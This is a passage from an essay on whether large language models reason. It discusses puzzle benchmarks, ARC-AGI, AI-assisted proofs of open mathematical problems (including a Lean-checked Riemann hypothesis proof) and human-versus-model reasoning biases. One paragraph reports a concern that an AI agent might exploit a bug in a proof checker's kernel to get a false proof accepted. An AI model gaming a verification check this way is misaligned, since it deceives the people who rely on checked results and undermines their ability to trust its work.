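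GPT-4 almost always added correctly in base 10 but was much less accurate in base 9. Easier questions, such as which number comes next in the new base, tested whether it had misunderstood the instruction. Models could often answer these and still get the sums wrong. They generally did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the originals. They were also more accurate in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

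These results suggest that the models of 2023 had learned something between a general procedure and a set of habits tied to base 10. The results are now out of date. A year later, for example, the reasoning model o1-preview already did well on most of the unusual tasks that McCoy and colleagues gave it. Success on such tasks is modest evidence of reasoning, because addition in base 9 is the schoolbook method with one number changed. A model that passes can apply the method outside its usual setting, but it hasn't had to find a method itself.

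### Small models with known training data

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, removed the uncertainty about training data by training small transformers from scratch on artificial puzzles. Each puzzle applies two operations to a string of letters. One moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the other rotates the string. For example, moving the letters of SNOW 13 places gives FABJ, and then moving the first letter to the end gives ABJF. The models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

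The models were always right on combinations of operations they had seen in training. A model trained on every combination except moving the letters twice almost never gave a correct answer when asked for that one. Longer or shorter strings and unfamiliar prompt formats also caused failures. Sometimes a model wrote the wrong working but still got the right answer, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Rotating SNOW first gives NOWS, and moving those letters 13 places gives ABJF again.

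Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that reflects the distribution of the training data. They showed at least that a network can write perfect steps for familiar problems without having learned to recombine them, which is a good reason not to infer general ability from fluent steps.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is much weaker evidence about large models than about the networks it tested. Those networks were trained only on a few kinds of letter puzzle, which gave them little pressure to learn the two operations as separate steps that could be combined freely. Large models are trained on text in which people combine separate steps in millions of ways. A little extra training on the new combination also quickly fixed the failures. Zhao and colleagues count this as a patch rather than real generalisation, but it might equally mean that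 the networks had already learned most of what they needed. The experiment shows what happens after very narrow training, but not how much variety would be enough for generalisation.

### The Tower of Hanoi and its thousand moves

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Apple, attracted far more attention with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

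To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

On the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes worse. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

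Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the larger towers tested how much a model could write. If each move takes ten tokens, the 8,191 moves for thirteen discs take about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the 64,000 that Apple's team allowed. But ten discs need only about 10,000 tokens, and some models were already failing there. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the tallest towers but not those at ten discs.

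Small errors explain more of the failures because they accumulate. By LeCun's formula, a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right and never corrects a mistake will complete all 1,023 moves only 36% of the time.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs. They did well, which shows that they could write the method as code. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so their success is not evidence that they could work out a method they had not seen in training.

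Lawsen also pointed out that the Apple team had scored models as failing on puzzles that have no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. This objection doesn't apply to the smaller versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The Apple team suspected that larger river crossings were rare in its training data. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of novelty than the thousand-move towers, because the model did worse on the shorter but less familiar problem.

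Newer models may not have this weakness. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that OpenAI's models since GPT-5.5 don't share it. In the same essay, Kambhampati interprets the results as evidence of an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model has learned to follow, which later training has raised. Both explanations imply that newer models will solve taller towers, but they differ on whether performance would still collapse on even taller ones.

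### Puzzles with a new rule each time

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much practice it took, because enough training data or programming can produce skill at almost anything. He defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. By this definition, a pocket calculator shows no intelligence when it multiplies numbers it has never multiplied before, because its designers built in the whole skill.

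Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with the outputs that a rule produces from them, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new input. The rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles private.

In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, which have the same format, but the rules in the private set should have been new to it.

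The first version of the test was less resistant to crude methods than Chollet had hoped. Many entries to a 2020 competition tried huge numbers of small programs until one fitted the examples, and all the entries combined could solve 49% of the private puzzles. Later versions are designed to prevent this. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the aim as well as the rules, and the score depends on how few actions this takes. This version comes much closer to measuring efficiency, which the definition requires.

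A model may also reach the right answer through the wrong rule. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models for both the output grid and the rule on a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles (*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, 2025). When given the grids as text, the best models matched people's accuracy. But their rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, and relied more on "surface-level 'shortcuts'", as Quanta Magazine quotes the study.

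Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest object, and the puzzle is presented as text, with each colour written as a digit. If the largest object in every example also has the highest digit, then "keep the highest number" fits the examples, and it gives the right output whenever the same is true of the test. A solver that used this rule would have inferred it from the evidence in a new puzzle, so it is odd to deny that it reasoned at all. But it would have missed the abstraction that the puzzle was meant to test, and it would fail if the colours were changed so that the largest object no longer had the highest digit.

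When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but they still often described the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore made the models look too good with text and too bad with images. The rules they stated are imperfect evidence too, because a model can misdescribe its own method, as Haiku did when it explained how it adds.

### Problems nobody had solved

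Testing a model on open mathematical problems avoids most of these difficulties. The model has no known solution to copy, and a long proof can't be right by luck, as a multiple-choice answer can.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier and the list had not been updated. A model that appears to solve such a problem may be recalling the earlier solution from its training data.

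To avoid testing models on problems whose solutions they might have seen in training, the First Proof project asked mathematicians for results they had proved but not yet published. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers posted ten of these in February 2026 and gave companies and the public a week to solve them. Together, language models solved at least six. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

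The results since then concern problems too famous for anyone to have overlooked a solution. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most discussed in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

The AI results don't seem to come just from faster search. One exception disproves a claim about all whole numbers, and a computer can look for one by trying billions of candidates without any insight. But counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 78 out of 372, in a collection of results that OpenAI released in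 October.

Blind search is impractical for finding long proofs. If there are 20 possible moves at each step, there are about 10⁶⁵ sequences of 50 steps. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in 10²⁹. A system that finds long proofs must therefore be very good at choosing which steps to try.

### The Riemann hypothesis

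The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the function that begins

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. According to the hypothesis, every zero lies on the line where the real part of s is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this means the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected frequency.

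In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but made progress on the related question of how many of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. The journalist 冷眸 (2026), in *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，却刷新了沉寂数十年的数学下界*, adds that Claude first produced 650 ideas that didn't work, then coordinated 60 copies of itself, which read papers, ran numerical tests and checked one another's work. Instead of using the approach behind the earlier records, Claude returned to an older idea of Hugh Montgomery's and combined it with tools from scattered papers.

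On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof came without a paper. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

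The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof within a day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in the library, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs then checked the proof.

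They took this trouble partly because an AI agent might take the mathematical equivalent of a shortcut by exploiting a bug in the kernel to get a false proof accepted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people worried about this, though Breitner had never seen an agent try it without being asked. Alpöge's proof was also accepted by a checker that Breitner had just written, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent.

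The coloured grids are scored only on the answer, so a correct grid may come from an unintended rule. The proof, by contrast, contains the whole argument, and the checkers examined every step. It therefore meets the logician's standard, that each step must follow from what came before, more fully than most human writing does.

### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Two weeks later Google DeepMind announced a proof in a different part of number theory. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, so 6 is 2 × 3. If you also allow multiples of √−5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and neither product can be factored further. Each number system of this kind has a finite "class group", which measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

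In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. One prediction concerns the elements that cancel out when you combine five copies of them. Each number system's class group has 1, 5, 25 or some higher power of 5 of these elements, and the average over all systems based on the square roots of negative numbers should be exactly 2. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents proved this.

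The problem is a good test of whether a system can go beyond known methods. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding result for three copies in 1971. For five copies, nobody had shown even that the average was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). A system that had only learned to apply the 1971 argument to new cases would have failed on five copies, as people had for 55 years.

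### How much people and proof checkers contributed

Different combinations of people and programs solved these problems, so the table lists who did what instead of crediting "AI" for all of them.

| Result (2026) | People | Models | Proof checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More zeros on Riemann's line, August | A staff member set the task, and mathematicians validated the paper | Claude, coordinating 60 copies of itself | Claude also wrote a formal proof | Anthropic; 冷眸 |
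| OpenAI's 372 results, October | Mostly a single prompt for each | Mostly one agent for each | Complete Lean proofs for 42% | Leech and colleagues |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge guided the work for months | Internal Claude models | The entire proof is in Lean | Torres; Lean community blog |
| Cohen–Lenstra case, December | One mathematician, Carlo Pagano | Two systems of agents, running on an internal Gemini 4 | One of the systems put the main theorems into Lean | 新智元 |

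Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge contributed considerably to the result and that current AI could not have done it alone. That seems a fair description of what happened, although nobody has tested what Claude would have done with a less gifted collaborator. We therefore can't credit the model with every good idea in the proof. But Alpöge had no solution to pass on, so his guidance doesn't mean Claude was copying.

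OpenAI's results are better evidence about what a model can do with little help. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. People had played a larger part in an earlier batch of ten. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them.

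Proof checkers also make it harder to tell how much of the reasoning to credit to the model. If an agent writes a step, sends it to Lean, and tries again whenever Lean rejects it, then Lean supplies some of the rigor we expect from a reasoner. The combined system follows the rules of logic exactly, even though the model may only be making good guesses. Chaudhuri found that a basic agent that only alternated between writing and checking could reproduce all nine of the Erdős solutions, though it cost more on the hardest problems.

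That description doesn't fit every case. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be the same distance apart. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had checked the model's work along the way, Bubeck said the model hadn't needed it, just as people don't use Lean when they reason. If so, the model kept a long argument consistent by itself.

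### Old methods in new places

None of these complete solutions can have been in the training data, so the models didn't retrieve them. A more careful sceptical view is still possible, because the pieces may well have been there.

Kambhampati's working hypothesis, which he described to Quanta Magazine, is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval". In his account, they absorb a vast number of examples of what steps look like and assemble a plausible result that something else can verify.

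Some evidence suggests that models solve new problems using ideas from their training data. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions. The technique replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a different field. Sauer had published on it, so the model had probably read about it. Claude's work on the zeros of the zeta function also drew on decades-old ideas.

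Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" because the two problems were so different. He also remarked that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. Anyone who calls this reasoning when Sauer does it but retrieval when a model does it needs to identify a difference in how they do it, other than that the model used a method it had learned from someone else.

Anyone who describes this as "approximate retrieval" also has to explain how the system selects an old method that will work on a problem nobody has connected with it. If resemblance between texts is enough, success should depend on how closely the wording and setting match earlier uses of the method, and Sauer's two problems seem unlikely to match closely. If the system has to recognise that two problems share a structure despite being described very differently, it is doing much of what people mean by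 reasoning by analogy.

A developer could train a model on mathematics with every use of some technique removed, then set problems that need it. If the model reinvented the technique, this would be direct evidence that it can solve problems requiring a method absent from its training. The experiment would be expensive, and it would be hard to confirm that no trace of the technique remained. The published proofs can't provide such a direct test, because the models had been trained on most of mathematics.

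We also can't learn much from these results about what went on inside the models. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results, with compressed summaries of the model's attempts instead of the original working. The finished proofs don't show how the model found them, just as a mathematician's written proof may leave out how they came up with the idea.

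Human experts can still study the ideas in a proof, even if they can't study the process that produced it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how mathematicians have worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of Riemann's claim, which rules out zeros in only part of the region where they might have been. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that, after the unit distance result, people took only a week to adapt its main technique and disprove another major conjecture. Because others could reuse the technique, the result was more than a series of steps that happened to pass a check.

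The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis hasn't reached that stage. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that it doesn't qualify as a proof, because a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They may be right about what mathematicians want from proofs, but an author can reason without enlightening readers, and plenty of human reasoning has been unintelligible to everyone else.

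### How far the ability extends

Even the best results are weak evidence of how reliably a model solves new problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. It later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of problems.

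Solving 9% of problems that no one had solved before is remarkable, and failing on the other 91% is not evidence against reasoning. But the successes alone don't show what the solved problems have in common. They may be the ones that can be solved by combining known methods in unexpected ways, while those that need an entirely new theory remain unsolved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, and treats their significance as a separate question.

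The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens the suspicion that AI systems only solve famous problems that happen to suit them. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that people had for decades named this problem as the sign of a very powerful system. They therefore could not have chosen it because a machine had already solved it.

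It is still a mathematical problem, and mathematics suits language models unusually well because a program can check a proof. Developers can therefore reward correct proofs during training, and agents can discard bad ones as they work. Kambhampati thinks this explains why reasoning models have improved so steadily in mathematics and programming. A historian weighing conflicting documents, or a doctor whose patient has symptoms that fit no known disease, also faces a problem that is new in structure and perhaps in method, but no program can check the conclusion. Solving open problems in number theory doesn't show that a model can solve problems of this kind. Testing that requires cases whose answers became known only after the model's training ended.

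## Mistakes, human comparison and degrees of reasoning

Failing to solve an open mathematical problem isn't evidence that a model can't reason, but failing to solve an easy one might be. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", which a young child can do. Whether such a mistake counts against reasoning depends on what caused it and on whether people who can reason make similar mistakes.

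### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. A student who cheats performs well without the competence, and a nervous student may fail despite having it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, a definition that also fits machines. They complain that researchers often use the distinction to explain away a model's successes but rarely its failures.

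The trouble models have counting the letters in "strawberry" has an explanation of this kind. A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so never get the separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception, like being unable to read small print.

A test's format can also hide an ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, asked models to reply "1" or "2" to indicate which sentence was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They often got better results by comparing the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. A model that always replied "1" would get only half the questions right, even if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability every time.

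Other tests require memory or time. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models were good at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without a tool. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal computation before answering. In one puzzle, someone puts glow sticks in jars, then needs larger jars because something is too big, and the model has to say what. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

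Without testing, these explanations could excuse any failure. A researcher can test one by removing the extra demand and leaving the rest of the problem unchanged. If a model with a counting tool still fails the shuffled puzzles, counting wasn't the only difficulty. The demand also has to be separate from the ability in question. For example, spelling is separate from the ability to plan a journey, but keeping the destination in mind throughout is part of it.

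A comparison can also favour people if they get help that the models don't. In one study of verbs in deeply nested sentences, people beat language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The examples may have shown the models what the task was or taught them something new.

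### Four cards and some cigarettes

People make many mistakes in logic even when they understand the instructions. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7, and participants have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other".

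The answer is D and 7, because a D without a 3 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. Many people choose the 3, which can't break the rule whatever is on its other side. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fewer than 10% of people chose the right pair. The task gets much easier if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

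Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new versions of the task for people and for five language models. According to their 2022 preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, they first recruited 625 people. This group did badly on the cards, so they recruited another 360 and offered them a bonus for the right answer. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, which gave a one in six chance of guessing correctly, and people overall did not reliably do better than that. The slowest 15% did, but only on realistic rules. The models also tended to do better on realistic rules, and the large ones generally did better than people.

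The researchers also asked whether conclusions followed from their premises. Suppose no addictive things are cheap but some cigarettes are. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, since every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. But the conclusion is true, and in a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted arguments like this 92% of the time. They accepted equally invalid arguments only 8% of the time when the conclusion was unbelievable, such as that some cigarettes are not addictive. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives these figures and also reports that people accepted valid arguments 92% of the time if the conclusion was believable and 46% if it wasn't.

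All five models in the 2024 study were also more accurate when belief and logic agreed. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites similar findings for other rules of inference. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 newer models on 160 arguments. The table compares three of these models with the people in the 1983 experiment, who judged different arguments.

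| Who judged the arguments | Correct when belief and logic agreed (%) | Correct when they conflicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People in 1983 | 92 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |

Human accuracy varies with the test. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, people were right 99% of the time when belief and logic agreed and 55% of the time when they conflicted.

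Llama's gap probably exaggerates its bias. Half of the arguments used nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. A program that always answered "incorrect" would therefore score 78% in the first column and 26% in the second, even though belief had no influence on its answers. Llama accepted fewer than half of the valid arguments, and this general tendency to reject arguments could account for about 23 points of its 32-point gap. The best models have almost no gap.

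People who show the bias may still be following the logic. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believable conclusions made people more willing to answer "valid", but didn't generally make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

### What shared mistakes prove

Lampinen and colleagues use these results against critics who say that models aren't really reasoning because they use rules of thumb or do better with familiar material. People do both, so if reasoning required perfect logic that ignores content, hardly anybody would reason. This argument works even if models' mistakes are completely different from people's, because it depends only on the human results.

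The similarity between people and models is weaker evidence that they reach their answers in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied bad inferences from human writing, or that people and models may both have learned to rely on what is usually true because it usually helps. If the errors were copied, a model could repeat them without going through the process that produced them in people. Grzankowski and colleagues give another example of a shared error. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although it was Noah's Ark, and early or small models often did the same.

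Models make some mistakes that people rarely make, which could mean that they use a different process. In the card task, people often chose the two cards the rule mentioned, or both cards for the same half of the rule. The models did this less often, but were more likely than people were to choose a card like the F, which is irrelevant to the rule. Lampinen and colleagues agree that a different process is possible, but some of the differences shrank when they scored the models' answers in another way.

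Abe and colleagues found that nine open-weight models made errors closer to people's. All nine did better on rules about duties, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is blood, than on arbitrary rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 100% of the duty rules right and 70% of the arbitrary ones. The models also tended to choose cards that the rule mentioned, which psychologists call matching bias, though the reasoning models made fewer errors on arbitrary rules and those often went against this tendency. Matching sometimes gives the right answer. If the rule is that a card with an odd number does *not* have a capital letter, and the cards include 7 and D, those are the cards to turn over. On rules about duties, the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the correct card for the second half of the rule 55% of the time when neither half contained a "not", and 95% when only the second half did.

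A process that differs from ours isn't necessarily worse. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is dismissing a model's ability because it works differently from ours. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that every failure reveals a missing ability, when format or time may be responsible. A network that learns a general way of adding that no person uses can still add, unlike a table of memorised sums. A strange mistake is therefore most informative when it shows that a method is narrow. One misjudged syllogism is weak evidence of this compared with accepting every argument that ends in a true sentence, which suggests that the system isn't checking the logic.

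Researchers may also compare models with an idealised person. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. An experimenter does this by excusing people's slips as tiredness but counting every slip by a model as a failure to reason. Human abilities are a reasonable starting point, since we know them best, but that doesn't make every human feature a requirement for reasoning.

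### Models that may not be answering

Some of the evidence about mistakes comes from base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model's output may not be an attempt to answer the question. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain why it is wrong, and a base model might likewise continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is a mistake. A marking program that reads only the letter would record an error in reasoning.

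Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". A model could complete it by finding the name that has appeared only once and copying that name and the words after it. This gives "Sam made dinner", which is valid. If the middle sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same method gives "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, because Sam might have made dinner even if Ann didn't have lunch.

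They gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most of the models usually wrote the conclusion that the copying method predicts, whether or not that conclusion was valid. But the researchers didn't look inside these models to check that they were copying, and a model with perfect logic might have written the same thing. Nothing interesting follows from the second prompt, but a writer who has put "Therefore" will usually state a conclusion, and "Ann had lunch" is the obvious candidate. A model whose task is to predict what the writer will put next would be right to choose it.

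This makes both a base model's mistakes and its successes weak evidence about whether it can reason. Comparing the probabilities it gives to different completions can help, because this doesn't require the model to follow an instruction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a system can keep track of someone's false belief, in which a base model may be unable to reply in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability.

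Following an argument helps a network predict the argument's last line, so training may reward good reasoning even though nobody intended it to. Chan and colleagues therefore go too far when they call any ability of a base model to produce good reasoning "purely incidental" to its training objective. They concede that developers sometimes mix questions and correct answers into pretraining data, but reply that the data still contains many deliberate mistakes.

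Their criticism also can't explain away the effect of believability, since two of the five models in the 2024 study were instruction-tuned and also showed it. The criticism is more of a problem for work on the mechanism. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites research by Geonhee Kim and colleagues which found that models learn a content-independent way of handling syllogisms, but one entangled with their knowledge of the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) adds that attention heads carrying beliefs can contaminate this process. This would be a clear case of a model having the competence to reason while its beliefs interfere, but Chan and colleagues point out that Kim's team studied only base models.

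### A line, a cluster, a scale or a profile

If people and models both reason imperfectly, a criterion for reasoning needs a limit on how much imperfection it allows. Lawrence and Maasch require exact application of a rule, while Højer's limits would let a researcher set a lower standard. With a pass mark of 70% on the 160 arguments, nine of the 14 models would pass, including one that rejected more than half of the valid arguments, but Llama 3.3 70B would fail with 69.8%. The people in the 1983 experiment, who averaged about 60% on their own test, would also fail. A pass mark is useful for deciding whether to trust a system with a job, but it is hard to believe that reasoning begins at 70%.

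Another option is to treat reasoning as a cluster of features, none of which is required. Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point about games, which may involve competition, rules, skill or luck, though none of these is common to all games. Ali Boyle's account of "investigative kinds", which Millière and Rathkopf adopt, similarly uses human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as necessary conditions. The study of goal-directedness in grid worlds collected evidence in roughly this way, by combining several tests of behaviour with probes. A cluster can accommodate unfamiliar minds, but an ordinary satnav would also have several of the features, since it follows rules, represents a destination and compares routes. Somebody still has to decide how many features are enough and whether some matter more than others.

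Lampinen and colleagues suggest that logical reasoning is a matter of degree, for people as well as models, and that education may improve it. A recent competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11, put systems on a single scale that combined their accuracy with their content effect (CE), the influence of believability on their answers:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

If accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 when its content effect is 0, but only 34 when it is 5. Random guessing would score about 50, because it is right half the time and has no content effect. If we treat the 65-point gap in the 1983 experiment as a content effect, its participants would score about 11. The formula might encourage engineers to remove the last traces of bias, but it would be a very odd measure of reasoning ability. Anyone who combines different qualities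 into a single score has to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of another.

A profile lists each ability separately. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago. Both species are good at some things and bad at others, so a test built around either will underrate the other. Poddar and colleagues' results are a small profile of this kind. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same verdict on ordinary and nonsense versions of an argument 92.1% of the time, but only 59.2% of its verdicts were right. Its consistency is weak evidence of logical thinking, because it came mainly from nearly always answering "incorrect".

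Accuracy and consistency tended to rise together across the 14 models, so a single scale would usually rank them sensibly on this narrow test. It would be less useful for comparing a model that proves theorems but loses track of a long conversation with a person who can follow the conversation but can't prove theorems. A profile describes both, and it is the most useful of the four for predicting what a system will get wrong. However, it only addresses whether a system reasons by replacing that question with several others.

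### Dennett's test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would judge an attribution of reasoning by how well it works. To predict a chess computer's next move, you could trace the current through its circuits, but assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules is far easier. Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance". Grzankowski and colleagues summarise his view as the claim that attributing mental states is justified if it predicts behaviour well. We can apply the same test to reasoning by checking whether attributing it to a model predicts the model's behaviour better than simpler explanations do.

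The syllogism results allow a rough version of this comparison. The table shows how often each of three hypotheses would have predicted a model's answers. The last row is calculated from the error rates that Poddar and colleagues report.

| Hypothesis | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts valid arguments and rejects others | 99.3 | 59.2 |
| It accepts believable conclusions and rejects others | 51.9 | 73.7 |
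| It always answers "incorrect" | 53 | 91 |

By this standard, we are justified in saying that Gemini follows the logic of these arguments, but there is no point in saying the same about the small Llama model. A model can make some mistakes and still pass the test, because the hypothesis that it follows the logic only has to do better than its rivals. The test also meets the independence requirement.

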